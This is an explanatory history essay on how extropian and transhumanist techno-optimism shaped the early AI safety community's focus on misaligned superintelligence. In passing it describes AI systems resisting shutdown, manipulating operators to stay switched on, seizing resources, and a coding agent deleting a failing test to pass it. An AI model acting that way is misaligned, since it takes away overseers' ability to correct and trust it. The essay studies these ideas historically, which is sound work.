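# How techno-optimist origins shaped which AI risks the early safety community prioritized

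## Who were the extropians and the first AI safety advocates?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, especially once it becomes more capable than people. Governments, universities and the companies that build AI all work on it now. Around 2000 hardly anyone did, and the few who did had mostly met on internet mailing lists about life extension, nanotechnology and copying human minds into computers. They were transhumanists, who thought people should use technology to overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other basic human constraints. Many had become transhumanists through extropianism, the largely libertarian and strongly optimistic branch of the movement that the philosopher Max More founded in California at the end of the 1980s.

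These people were techno-optimists in the sense that they expected technology to transform life for the better, but not all of them expected it to be safe. In 1986 Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the first book on molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom). That year he and Christine Peterson also set up the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for the technology. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that such machines could help abolish most disease and ageing, but could also lead to the rapid building of vast arsenals. A technology powerful enough to end ageing could also do a great deal of damage, so people who took the benefits seriously had more reason than most to think about the dangers.

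### Four kinds of danger

People who worry about AI worry about quite different things. The quarrel over the transhumanist inheritance is mostly about how the early advocates ranked these four:

- Misalignment is an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend. A programmer tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test. The early advocates feared the same kind of error in a machine too capable for anyone to stop.
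- Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm, as when someone with no training in chemistry gets a chatbot to talk them through making a nerve agent. The chatbot does what its user wants, and that is the trouble.
- Power concentration is a small group gaining lasting, unaccountable control through AI. A president whose soldiers are machines no longer has to wonder whether they will refuse to fire on a crowd.
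- Near-term harms come from AI systems already in use, and include discrimination, surveillance and lost work. Hiring software that learns from a firm's past choices may mark down women because the firm used to.

These categories overlap. A network of police cameras is a near-term harm today, and it becomes a tool of permanent rule if the wrong government inherits it. Several of these dangers could also become existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nobody on the mailing lists of 1995 sorted dangers under these headings, so applying them to old documents takes some care.

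### More's principles

More started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 with Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow and coined the word "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The first issue had a print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. An email list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and a first conference in 1994. Bostrom thinks the list may have mattered most. He considers many of the posts poor, but the best of them well ahead of anything in print about future technologies.

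*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post announcing a new interface to the old messages, names members including Bostrom and Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographers Hal Finney and Wei Dai, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, appears in nearly every later part of this history. The movement looked eccentric to outsiders. The Observer (1995) reported on extropian T-shirts, an extropian handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!"

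The movement had a written creed, *The Extropian Principles*, which More kept revising. He posted version 2.6 to the list for newcomers who had never read it (More, 1996). That version has five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order.

Dynamic optimism, which More later renamed practical optimism, is more a rule about how to act than a forecast. More says extropians should expect good outcomes because the expectation motivates them to act, and he contrasts this with a passive faith that God, the state or extraterrestrials will fix things. They should acknowledge problems without letting them "dominate our thinking and our direction". This principle might lead someone to work on a danger that everybody else ignores, but it might equally make anyone who keeps talking about catastrophe look like a defeatist. In the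 same document, More scolds environmentalists for "irresponsible doomsday predictions".

Self-transformation means improving one's own body, mind and character through methods ranging from meditation and smart drugs to uploading, the transfer of a mind into a computer. Politically, it means that individuals weigh the risks for themselves, and Max More wanted extropians to resist any state that imposed its own judgement of whether a method of self-experimentation was safe. This principle works tolerably well for a drug that harms only the person who takes it, but it gives much less guidance about a technology whose failure would kill people who never agreed to the experiment. The 1996 text offers little on that problem beyond a clause favouring "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies".

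Spontaneous order is the idea, familiar from free-market economics, that good arrangements can arise without anyone planning them. More's examples include biological evolution, the brain and above all the market, where prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. He concluded that no group of experts could understand and control a whole society, and looked forward to a system of scattered power that would replace democracy as well as dictatorship. The extropians therefore did have a theory of dangerous power, but it was about the power of the state.

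Two years later, More (1998) replaced spontaneous order with "open society" in *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0. This milder principle favours free speech, the rule of law and decentralised power, and leaves room for many kinds of institution. Readers' politics changed more slowly. The sociologist James Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, cites an early 2002 poll of list participants in which 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. More than 80% of extropians in the polling were male and more than half were under 30. These figures cover only people on the list who answered. They also date from after people with other views had begun to join, so the libertarian share was probably higher in the mid-1990s.

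### Three currents

By the end of the decade, there were at least three organised transhumanist groups. The libertarian extropians were the oldest and most vocal.

Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to welcome transhumanists of all political views and to have the academic respectability that the extropians lacked. The Association started a scholarly journal and wrote a founding statement, the Transhumanist Declaration. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

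The Declaration and More's principles treat disaster differently. The Declaration, as Hughes reprints it, says it would be tragic if technophobia and needless bans blocked the benefits of technology, but also if "intelligent life went extinct" through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. Hughes writes that the extropians, by contrast, generally dismissed such talk, treating catastrophes as easy to fix or as acceptable given the rewards. Hughes was not a neutral observer, since he had become the Association's secretary and wanted transhumanists to accept government regulation. But More's own later account partly agrees with his. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013) recalls that early discussions tended to stress the positive because transhumanists were still trying to persuade a sceptical culture that any of this was possible, and that fuller attention to risk came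 as the movement grew. It adds that thinking about risk was never entirely absent. The early emphasis on the positive is reasonably safe to accept, because the movement's founder and one of its sharper critics both describe it.

The contrast is only partial. The Declaration also holds that people have a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage if they are open to it than if they prohibit it, which is compatible with More's views. More also contributed to the Association's founding documents.

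The Singularitarians cared about one event, the Singularity, which is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change expected to follow. The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that humanity would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years. Not all transhumanists believed this. Max More mentioned the Singularity in 1996 as something that "some of us" expected, and dropped it from the corresponding passage in 1998.

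Yudkowsky thought the extropians talked too much and did too little, so in April 1999, aged nineteen, he started a separate list. In *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999), his announcement to the extropians, he described people interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He hoped to attract internet tycoons, AI researchers and science-fiction authors, and said the cause had plenty of brains but not enough money. The charter barred discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality, with narrow exceptions, and of "whether a future is desirable in principle". Members could still debate those subjects on the extropians' list. The rule shows that they regarded these questions as settled, though it was meant to keep a working list on topic and doesn't prove that they never thought about ethics.

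The word "Singularitarian" originally meant someone who believed a Singularity was coming. Several years later, Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined it as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". He also required Singularitarians to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, a condition he called globalism. This excluded anyone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind.

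Some people belonged to more than one of these groups, and historians have divided them in other ways. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studies transhumanist writing on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. She finds three different visions of the future, based on partly conflicting liberal ideas about what drives history: the free individual, the market, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. The last idea is much closer to the views of Bostrom's utilitarian colleagues than to More's free-market views. "Transhumanist origins" therefore covers more than one political tradition, even though critics have since grouped these movements and some later ones under a single acronym, TESCREAL.

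### From a mailing list to institutions

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on SL4, another of Yudkowsky's mailing lists, to 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky had proposed that most people cannot think clearly about technologies too many steps beyond the ones they know, and he graded ideas by how far out they lay. The list was named after the furthest grade, "shock level four". *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, describes joining the extropians list in the late 1990s, probably because of nanobots or cryonics, and following Yudkowsky to SL4. Members there often debated whether an AI with general, human-like abilities would be safe or dangerous by default, and after many arguments the participant came to believe it would be dangerous. The memoir is one person's memory, written some twenty years later and vague about dates,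 but it describes the route that other early members also took.

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 as a nonprofit to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. When the extropian artist Natasha Vita-More asked on a mailing list whether the institute meant to do research about the Singularity or to "exercise a belief system", Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence" (quoted in Atkins, 2000, *Re*). In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote at the start of that year, he set 2010 as the target date and said 2005 would be better.

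The method was to be a seed AI, a program that would repeatedly improve its own design until it exceeded human ability. The Institute soon added a second project, Friendly AI, its name for a superintelligence built to benefit people. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an early notice that includes the Singularity Institute's description of itself, lists both projects and adds that the staff had begun to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. By then Yudkowsky had started to doubt that a superintelligence would automatically be kind. The Institute's public language took longer to change. In April 2004 the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* quoted the Institute's self-description, which still read "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". That text may have been out of date, so it is weak evidence of what the staff believed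 in 2004.

In 2005 Bostrom became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, where philosophers could study existential risk professionally. From 2006 the Singularity Institute ran the Singularity Summits, public conferences that it first organised with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Meanwhile, Hanson and Yudkowsky were writing about systematic mistakes in reasoning on a shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. LessWrong, the community website that Yudkowsky launched in 2009, grew out of that blog. The interest in bias was connected to concerns about AI. The memoir's author recalls that by the end of the SL4 years many members believed that AI would be dangerous and that they reasoned too badly to help. Max More considers the preoccupation with bias on both sites a transhumanist habit.

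The "early safety community" usually means the Singularity Institute, SL4, the Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong, from about 2000 to 2014. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the work of the community's first dozen years as closely tied to transhumanism, and names Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as key funders. The community was very small, and in 2011 the Singularity Institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. The institute sold its name and the Summits in December 2012, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

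## How did enthusiasts for superintelligence come to fear it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky spent the late 1990s trying to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible, and he has spent most of the years since warning that it could kill everyone. He described this change in a dozen blog posts in 2008, which he later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017). He meant the posts to illustrate how irrational beliefs work, and stories told to make a point tend to be tidier than the events they describe. The archive of the extropians' mailing list preserves a lot of what he wrote at the time. The two records agree on most of what happened but differ on how sure he had been that a superintelligence would be kind.

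Yudkowsky was only one member of the community, but his conversion matters more than most because he co-founded the Singularity Institute and started the mailing lists where many of the others first argued about AI.

### Regulators as the enemy

In *Raised in Technophilia*, one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky recalls reading *A Step Farther Out* at nine. In that book, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions that the Earth was about to run out of resources. Yudkowsky grew up seeing the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards since the Dark Ages as the good guys, and the kind of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines as the bad guys. He particularly despised people in the middle, who said that technology was fine when properly regulated and set up committees to show how careful they were. His father used to say that if the present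 system had existed a century earlier, it would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry.

Yudkowsky had quoted that saying in nearly the same words eight years earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity*, so he did not invent it in hindsight. The signature of an email he sent in January 2000 includes "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

Yudkowsky also had an argument for the hostility. His example in 2008 was the US Food and Drug Administration. By the figures he cites, its slow approvals prevent about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful medicines off the market, but cause at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful ones. The casualties from delay also go unseen. This reasoning is sensible for medicines, because a bad drug harms a limited number of people before doctors stop prescribing it. It doesn't work for a technology whose first serious failure leaves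 nobody to learn from it. He writes that this possibility had never occurred to him: "Lives could be lost, but not the Future."

### The nanotechnology debate of 1997

In November 1996, Yudkowsky was still an enthusiast for superintelligence. In *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he wrote to tell a stranger who had praised the technology in Fortune magazine that far more powerful ways of enhancing intelligence lay beyond it. The danger that later changed his view was a weapon that had nothing to do with AI.

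Nine months later the extropians were arguing about whether anyone could survive it. Yudkowsky later placed the debate in "1997 or 1998", and the surviving messages date from August and September 1997. The familiar worry was "grey goo", machines that escape by accident and copy themselves until they have consumed everything else. Yudkowsky thought people overrated that danger, and he worried more about "black goo", machines designed as a weapon.

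Mark Grant, another member, mocked Bostrom's suggestion that the first country to get nanotechnology might dominate the world, since people could have said the same about gunpowder or the atom bomb. Yudkowsky answered that everyone can have nanotechnology because it reproduces. He thought the world might be about as stable as it was under nuclear deterrence if three or four powers had it, but that "we'd be doomed" if more than a hundred did, because it would be as if each of them owned a nuclear arsenal.

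Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist with a background in neuroscience, argued that defence was easier than attack. He sketched an artificial immune system with diamond-like walls between compartments, sensors to detect a breach, and swarms of simple "antibodies" that would stick to invaders and gum them up. Yudkowsky replied that no rigid shell survives explosives. An attacker could blow off a layer, digest the debris and repeat until the city was "the size of an apple core". Any defence would also have to withstand nuclear weapons, because an attacker would use them. By 4 September he and Bostrom more or less agreed that, with equal technology, whichever side surrounded the other would win, so a personal immune system could deal with a few spores but not with a sea of goo.

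Bostrom also found it striking how many of his fellow members assumed that an effective defence must exist, even in an unregulated world of many rival powers. He called this "blind faith" and suspected "some ideological prejudice at the bottom of this". So in 1997, a transhumanist was already charging, on the extropians' own list, that politics coloured the members' judgement of danger. Eric Watt Forste (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, objected more simply that these machines did not exist yet and that clumsy early versions would probably be easy to counter.

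Yudkowsky's memory of the debate is fairly accurate. He recalls pointing out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, which is roughly what he told Sandberg. But he was less categorical at the time. He allowed that a city with layered defences might survive a nuclear attack, and claimed only that black goo might, for all anyone knew, win every time on every planet.

The danger Yudkowsky had noticed was what this history calls misuse. He feared lone individuals as well as states. In a message that Bostrom quoted, he said he could not estimate how many people had the genius to design "death goo", but that one could take a supply of twisted ones for granted. This complicates any simple claim that techno-optimists could not see misuse. The first extinction risk he took seriously was people deliberately using a technology against each other, and he took it seriously because he believed the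 technology would work.

### Why AI had to come first

In his 2008 account, Yudkowsky went straight from noticing the danger to deciding that AI must arrive before nanotechnology. But in his 1997 messages he proposed moving everyone off the Earth, into separate space colonies, before anyone released nanotechnology. AI replaced space colonies as his solution at some point in the next year or so. In a September 1998 message to the list, he wrote that the only options were dying in a nuclear or nanotechnological war, or having a Singularity. In *Major Technologies*, from January 1999, he predicted that researchers at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, or even at the Foresight Institute would naively publish what they knew, and that somebody would then reduce the Earth to goo.

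The argument was that someone would build nanotechnology because it is useful and many people want it. Attack would beat defence, and too many people would have the means to attack, so war would follow. Only a mind well beyond the human level could prevent that. One way to get such a mind was to upload a person and enhance the copy, but uploading needed very advanced nanotechnology and would come long after nanotechnology weapons. An AI would need only computers, so the conclusion was to build one quickly.

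On 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky gave the list his estimates. They survive in a reply by den Otter, a member who disagreed with nearly all of them. His date for uploading refers to when the first human would become a superintelligence, which list members called a "Power".

| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| Seed AI becomes a superintelligence | 2006 | 2020 |
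| A human becomes a superintelligence | 2025 | 2040 |

He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". By the dates he considered realistic, the war would come at least five years before the AI. He thought speeding up AI was the only item on the list that anyone could do much about.

Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to be suspicious of this argument. He had decided in 1996 to devote his life to creating superintelligence, and when he noticed the danger of nanotechnology he continued with the same plan, "with a different reason". Billy Brown, another member, thought humanity would probably cope with nanotechnology even without an early AI, which removes the main premise of the race. But he wanted just as much speed, because every year's delay in reaching "practical immortality" meant more deaths. Brown said it was interesting that they had reached the same conclusion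 from completely different directions. Two people don't prove much, but the wish to hurry seems to have come before the arguments for it.

### Would a superintelligence be good?

Hurrying to build AI makes sense only if the AI is likely to help. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky traces his belief that it would to his parents, who told him that experience mattered more than intelligence, notably when he questioned their religion. He concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as another excuse to play down intelligence. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and nobody could explain cooperation puzzles to a chimpanzee, so he decided that superintelligence must bring "supermorality".

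The messages from 1999 sound much less certain. Yudkowsky told the list that predicting how the Powers would treat people was "a fifty-fifty coinflip", and added, "I just don't know."

The two accounts can be reconciled. In a message sent the same day, he wrote that, with enough superintelligence, he and a fellow member would reach the same truth whatever ideas they had started with. He did not know whether that truth would leave a place for human beings. In the coinflip message, he imagined a case in which people were a poor use of the universe's resources, and said that he would then give up his own life to free his share. A superintelligence could be perfectly moral in this sense and still leave nobody alive. He also worried that a mind in the early stages might run amok before it became wise enough. The memoir is therefore right that he expected intelligence to lead to morality, but he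 did not think the project was safe. He accepted the coinflip because he thought it ten times likelier than all the other happy outcomes combined.

Den Otter disagreed, and thought a Power was more dangerous than nanotechnology. Nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas a Power would be to humans as God is to monkeys. He considered any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat, because nobody could predict it and everyone would be at its mercy. He recommended moving to Mars, working on uploading, and delaying the Singularity by almost any means until one could become a Power. Yudkowsky replied that if only one person could win, everybody would sabotage everybody else. He would rather take his chances with a Power than with "ravenous goo", which would certainly not change its mind about eating him. He argued that people were better off building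 an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of the odds that it would be hostile.

They were still arguing in January 2000. By then den Otter put the chance of superintelligences killing everyone at much more than 50%, thought a full nanotechnological war might be decades away, and found "a strong element of defeatism" in the rush to AI. Den Otter also rejected the argument from supermorality, seeing no reason to expect greater intelligence to bring greater kindness. Altruism, den Otter argued, evolved because it helps creatures who live among equals, and a mind that has surpassed all its rivals no longer needs it.

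Den Otter's plan was selfish and not very practical, but his diagnosis was close to the one Yudkowsky later adopted, and it came out of extropian politics. Den Otter expected all "Libertarians, anarchists, individualists" to agree that no Singularity was better than living at the mercy of posthuman gods. People who distrust a powerful state have an obvious reason to distrust a powerful machine. Extropian ideas could lead to fear of superintelligence as easily as to enthusiasm for it, and in 1999 both appeared on the same list.

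### *The Plan to Singularity*

At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky turned his argument into a timetable in *The Plan to Singularity*. Assuming that work on each technology continued at its current pace and that none of the others arrived first, he predicted AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, and gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010. AI would then come ten years too late to precede nanotechnology, but he thought money and talent could speed up AI fairly easily, and uploading hardly at all. He set 2010 as his target for AI because it was the nanotechnology deadline, and said it was not the most likely date.

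He thought no single laboratory could move that fast, so he planned to save the world by starting a commercial AI boom. Singularitarians would release a free AI architecture that made software cheaper to write, companies would adopt it for profit, and their improvements would flow back to the people building the seed AI. He did not think anyone could "afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity they got.

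He expected many people to react badly. He told supporters to be ready to "move against attempts to regulate the development of AI", and to evade any regulations that passed. He thought the project might have to relocate to Australia or, if necessary, China, and said it should keep copies of its materials offshore so that nobody could stop it leaving. If a government banned AI outright, contributors could go underground and submit encrypted code anonymously. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States and did not want people to prepare to disappear at a moment's notice.

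If one accepts the premises, this is less reckless than it sounds, because a regulator who delays AI by ten years lets the weapons arrive first. But the same document contains the remark about the saddle industry, and it was written by someone who had always regarded regulators as the enemy and now had an emergency that required defeating them. Readers cannot tell from the text how much of this opposition to regulators came from the emergency.

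He also wanted to protect the AI from interference by the institute's directors. In his "nightmare scenario", they lose their nerve when the seed AI is nearly ready and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", meaning built-in rules against harming people, like those of the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He considered leaving the seed AI alone one of the risks that mature people had to take. He planned more for losing the race to nanotechnology than for an AI that turned out badly. If nanotechnology came first, survival stations in space might keep some people alive, and a crude seed AI, designed in advance, could start running as soon as nanocomputers existed.

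Yudkowsky later added a note saying that much of the plan had become obsolete after July 2000 because seed AI now looked easier, so a private team might manage without an industry. This change, which had nothing to do with caution, made the project faster and less open.

### Bill Joy's alternative

Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, started from many of the same fears and reached the opposite conclusion. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Wired magazine published his essay in April. He had read Drexler in the 1980s and enjoyed it so much that he used to ask friends, as homework, to make a vampire using nanotechnology, with extra credit for an antidote. He stopped thinking about nanotechnology after physicists persuaded him that it might never work. When a colleague told him in 1999 that molecular electronics had become practical, he reread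 Drexler and was dismayed at how much of the section on dangers he had forgotten.

Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products can copy themselves. Building an atom bomb took rare materials and large facilities, but these technologies would need only knowledge, so small groups and even individuals could use them for mass destruction. He was no more hopeful about defence than Yudkowsky. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", an immune system for the biosphere, and Joy objected that nothing could stop it from attacking the biosphere. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%.

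But Joy expected intelligent robots by about 2030 and thought they might replace humanity, whereas Yudkowsky was relying on them to rescue it. Joy also believed that people could agree to stop. He called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unconditionally, and the 1972 international treaty that followed. He admitted that enforcement would be hard because companies were developing these technologies for commercial reasons. It would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, a code of ethics for scientists, and engineers brave enough to report their employers.

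*The Plan to Singularity* says to assume that at least one member of any large group will do the thing you are worried about, and this proposal is vulnerable to exactly that. The Soviet Union signed the treaty Joy admired and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. Yudkowsky's alternative had a weakness at least as bad, because he treated a coinflip with everyone's life as the cautious option based on a forecast about machines that nobody had built.

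### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depended on that forecast. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody in the debate used them. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if AI developers take their time. Let *a* be the chance that a rushed AI destroys humanity, and *b* the chance that a slower, more careful AI does. Assume that a rushed AI arrives before nanotechnology and, if it turns out well, prevents the war. Humanity then survives the rush with probability 1 − *a*. If developers wait, humanity has to survive both dangers, which has probability (1 − *n*)(1 − *b*).

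If careful work brings the AI risk down to *b* = 0.1, someone as gloomy about nanotechnology as Yudkowsky might set *n* = 0.7. Waiting then gives a 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 chance of survival, and rushing is better as long as *a* is below 0.73. Even an AI with a 50% chance of disaster meets that condition. But if Forste was right and *n* is only 0.05, waiting gives 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and rushing is better only if *a* is below 0.145. Rushing the same AI would then cut the chance of survival from about 86% to 50%. The better policy depends on which risk is larger, and in 2000 nobody had a good way of measuring either. By the end of 2015 there had been no nanotechnological war, and the machines to fight one did not exist.

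Supermorality, the idea that a superintelligence arrives at the same moral truth however people build it, also strengthens the case for rushing. If the idea is right, care makes no difference, *a* equals *b*, and rushing is better whenever the nanotechnology risk *n* is above zero, however small. Waiting helps only if designers can use the extra time to make the AI safer. The belief that intelligence leads to morality therefore supported the race argument more than the fear of grey goo did.

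### Giving up supermorality

That belief was already weakening in January 2000. In his exchange with den Otter, Yudkowsky gave even odds that the Powers would be nice, "or that no objective morality exists and Powers are freely programmable". If they are programmable, the outcome depends greatly on who programs them.

By October Yudkowsky was defending research on friendly AI against the charge that it was premature. The writer Damien Broderick had guessed that mainstream AI researchers would see it as fitting a horse-drawn buggy with a windscreen for breaking the sound barrier. The comparison reminded Yudkowsky of an old objection to grey goo, that a car does not go wild and learn to live on tree sap. He had answered that he would start worrying the day cars learned to reproduce, and now he talked of the day somebody built "a self-improving horse and buggy". He was applying a lesson from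 the nanotechnology debate, that a machine able to copy or improve itself may not stay within the limits its makers set.

*Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document from 2001, set out the goals and mental architecture that Yudkowsky thought would make an AI benevolent. Eighteen months earlier he had dreaded directors who wanted to interfere with the design for safety's sake, but now he believed that designers had to build benevolence in.

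The titles of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts suggest that he gave up his optimism gradually and reluctantly: "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth", "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth" and "My Naturalistic Awakening". In the first, he admits that he had treated morality as a mystery that a superintelligence would solve, which excused him from working out what he wanted it to do. In the last, he describes coming to see an AI as a physical process that steers the world towards whatever its design happens to aim at, with no inherent tendency towards goodness.

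Yudkowsky had admitted his mistake before 2008. He told the SL4 list in December 2004 that he had been wrong about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs", or superintelligences, which is a stronger belief than the even odds he had given in 1999. He thought he would have made the mistake even if people on the extropians' list had not kept pestering him about it, and pointed instead to his parents and others earlier in his life. He may have underestimated the list's influence, since people are poor judges of what shaped them and he had chosen to spend his teens among transhumanists. But it is hard to blame the list entirely, because den Otter had been telling him there since at least March 1999 that he was afraid of the wrong thing.

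## Why did they focus on a superintelligence with the wrong goals?

By 2001 Yudkowsky believed that designers had to build benevolence into a superintelligence, because it would not appear by itself. He ranked an unkind superintelligence as a bigger risk than nanotechnology, engineered plagues or a police state, and most of the early safety community agreed. Yudkowsky (2015) explained this choice in *The Value Loading Problem* with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly robbed banks because that was where the money was. He argued that more powerful minds have bigger effects on the world, so the most important problems in AI concern the most powerful minds. He added that this did not mean he expected superintelligence soon.

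But a superintelligence could matter enormously and still turn out well. The case for expecting it to go wrong has five premises:

1. A seed AI that is good enough at programming will improve itself quickly.
2. High intelligence can serve almost any goal.
3. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and to stop people switching it off.
4. Human values are hard to specify, so its makers will probably give it a goal that differs from what they want.
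5. The first such system gains decisive power, so nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

The argument is much weaker if any of its assumptions fails. A machine with a ridiculous goal is only a nuisance if its owners can unplug it, and a very powerful machine is no threat if its goals match people's goals.

### Wiener and Good

Parts of the argument are decades older than the extropians. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), considered a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including the nation's survival. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice,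 who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns.

In 1959, six years before his better-known paper on the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". He thought this might end in utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good wanted an association to study the problem and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

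These passages appear in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by lukeprog (2012), the username of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. The timeline starts in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who recommended destroying every machine. Wei Dai commented that the history was probably not worth the time it took to write, and Muehlhauser replied that it might reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

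The community knew about Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's own summary of the problem by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with his 1965 proposal. Wiener seems to have had less influence. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* remarks on the striking overlap between his article and the site's own discussions, which suggests that members had worked out similar ideas without him.

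### Rapid self-improvement

Yudkowsky (2006) gave the fullest early statement of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He argued that people have invented writing and science without much changing the brain that produced them, which is about the same as it was ten thousand years ago, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the inventing.

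Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added uranium layer by layer until each splitting atom set off slightly more than one other on average, and the reaction then grew by itself. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold, and he contrasted an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements with one that leads to 1.0006.

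He cared about such a small difference because it determines whether progress runs out or keeps growing. If each improvement leads on average to *k* more, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. When *k* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *k*), so a value of 0.9994 gives about 1,667 improvements before progress stops. At 1.0006 the total has no limit, and the number of new improvements per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds, which is less than twenty minutes if a computer takes one second per round.

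The argument is weakest in assuming that *k* stays the same. Neutrons are interchangeable, but programmers usually find the easy improvements first, so *k* might fall as the program gets better. Nobody had measured *k*. Yudkowsky admitted he had no precise calculation, though he thought a sharp jump more likely than not. He also wanted any plan to leave people no worse off if the jump never came.

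Good had supplied the basic mechanism. The transhumanists expected it to happen extremely fast and set out to bring it about. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that getting from today's computers to human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, and that the last step might take "days rather than years". He called this the singularity hypothesis and cited Vinge for it.

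### Paperclips

The same paper contains the best-known example in the field, Bostrom's superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It does this without malice, because a well-meaning team made a big mistake when designing its goals.

Bostrom argued that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it already has. An agent that wants X has no reason to turn itself into something that wants Y if that would make X less likely. This was his answer to the common objection that a superintelligence would notice that paperclips are pointless. He pointed out that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you was never really your friend. The same reasoning means that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, so a great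 deal depends on the goal it starts with. Bostrom limited the argument to minds with a clearly defined top goal, and he doubted that human beings have one.

Bostrom later named the general claim the orthogonality thesis in *The superintelligent will* (2012). It says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This is probably the least disputed of the five premises. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) complained about the jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

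The orthogonality thesis is also quite a weak claim. It implies that somebody could build a paperclip maximiser, but the rest of the argument has to show how likely anyone is to build one by accident.

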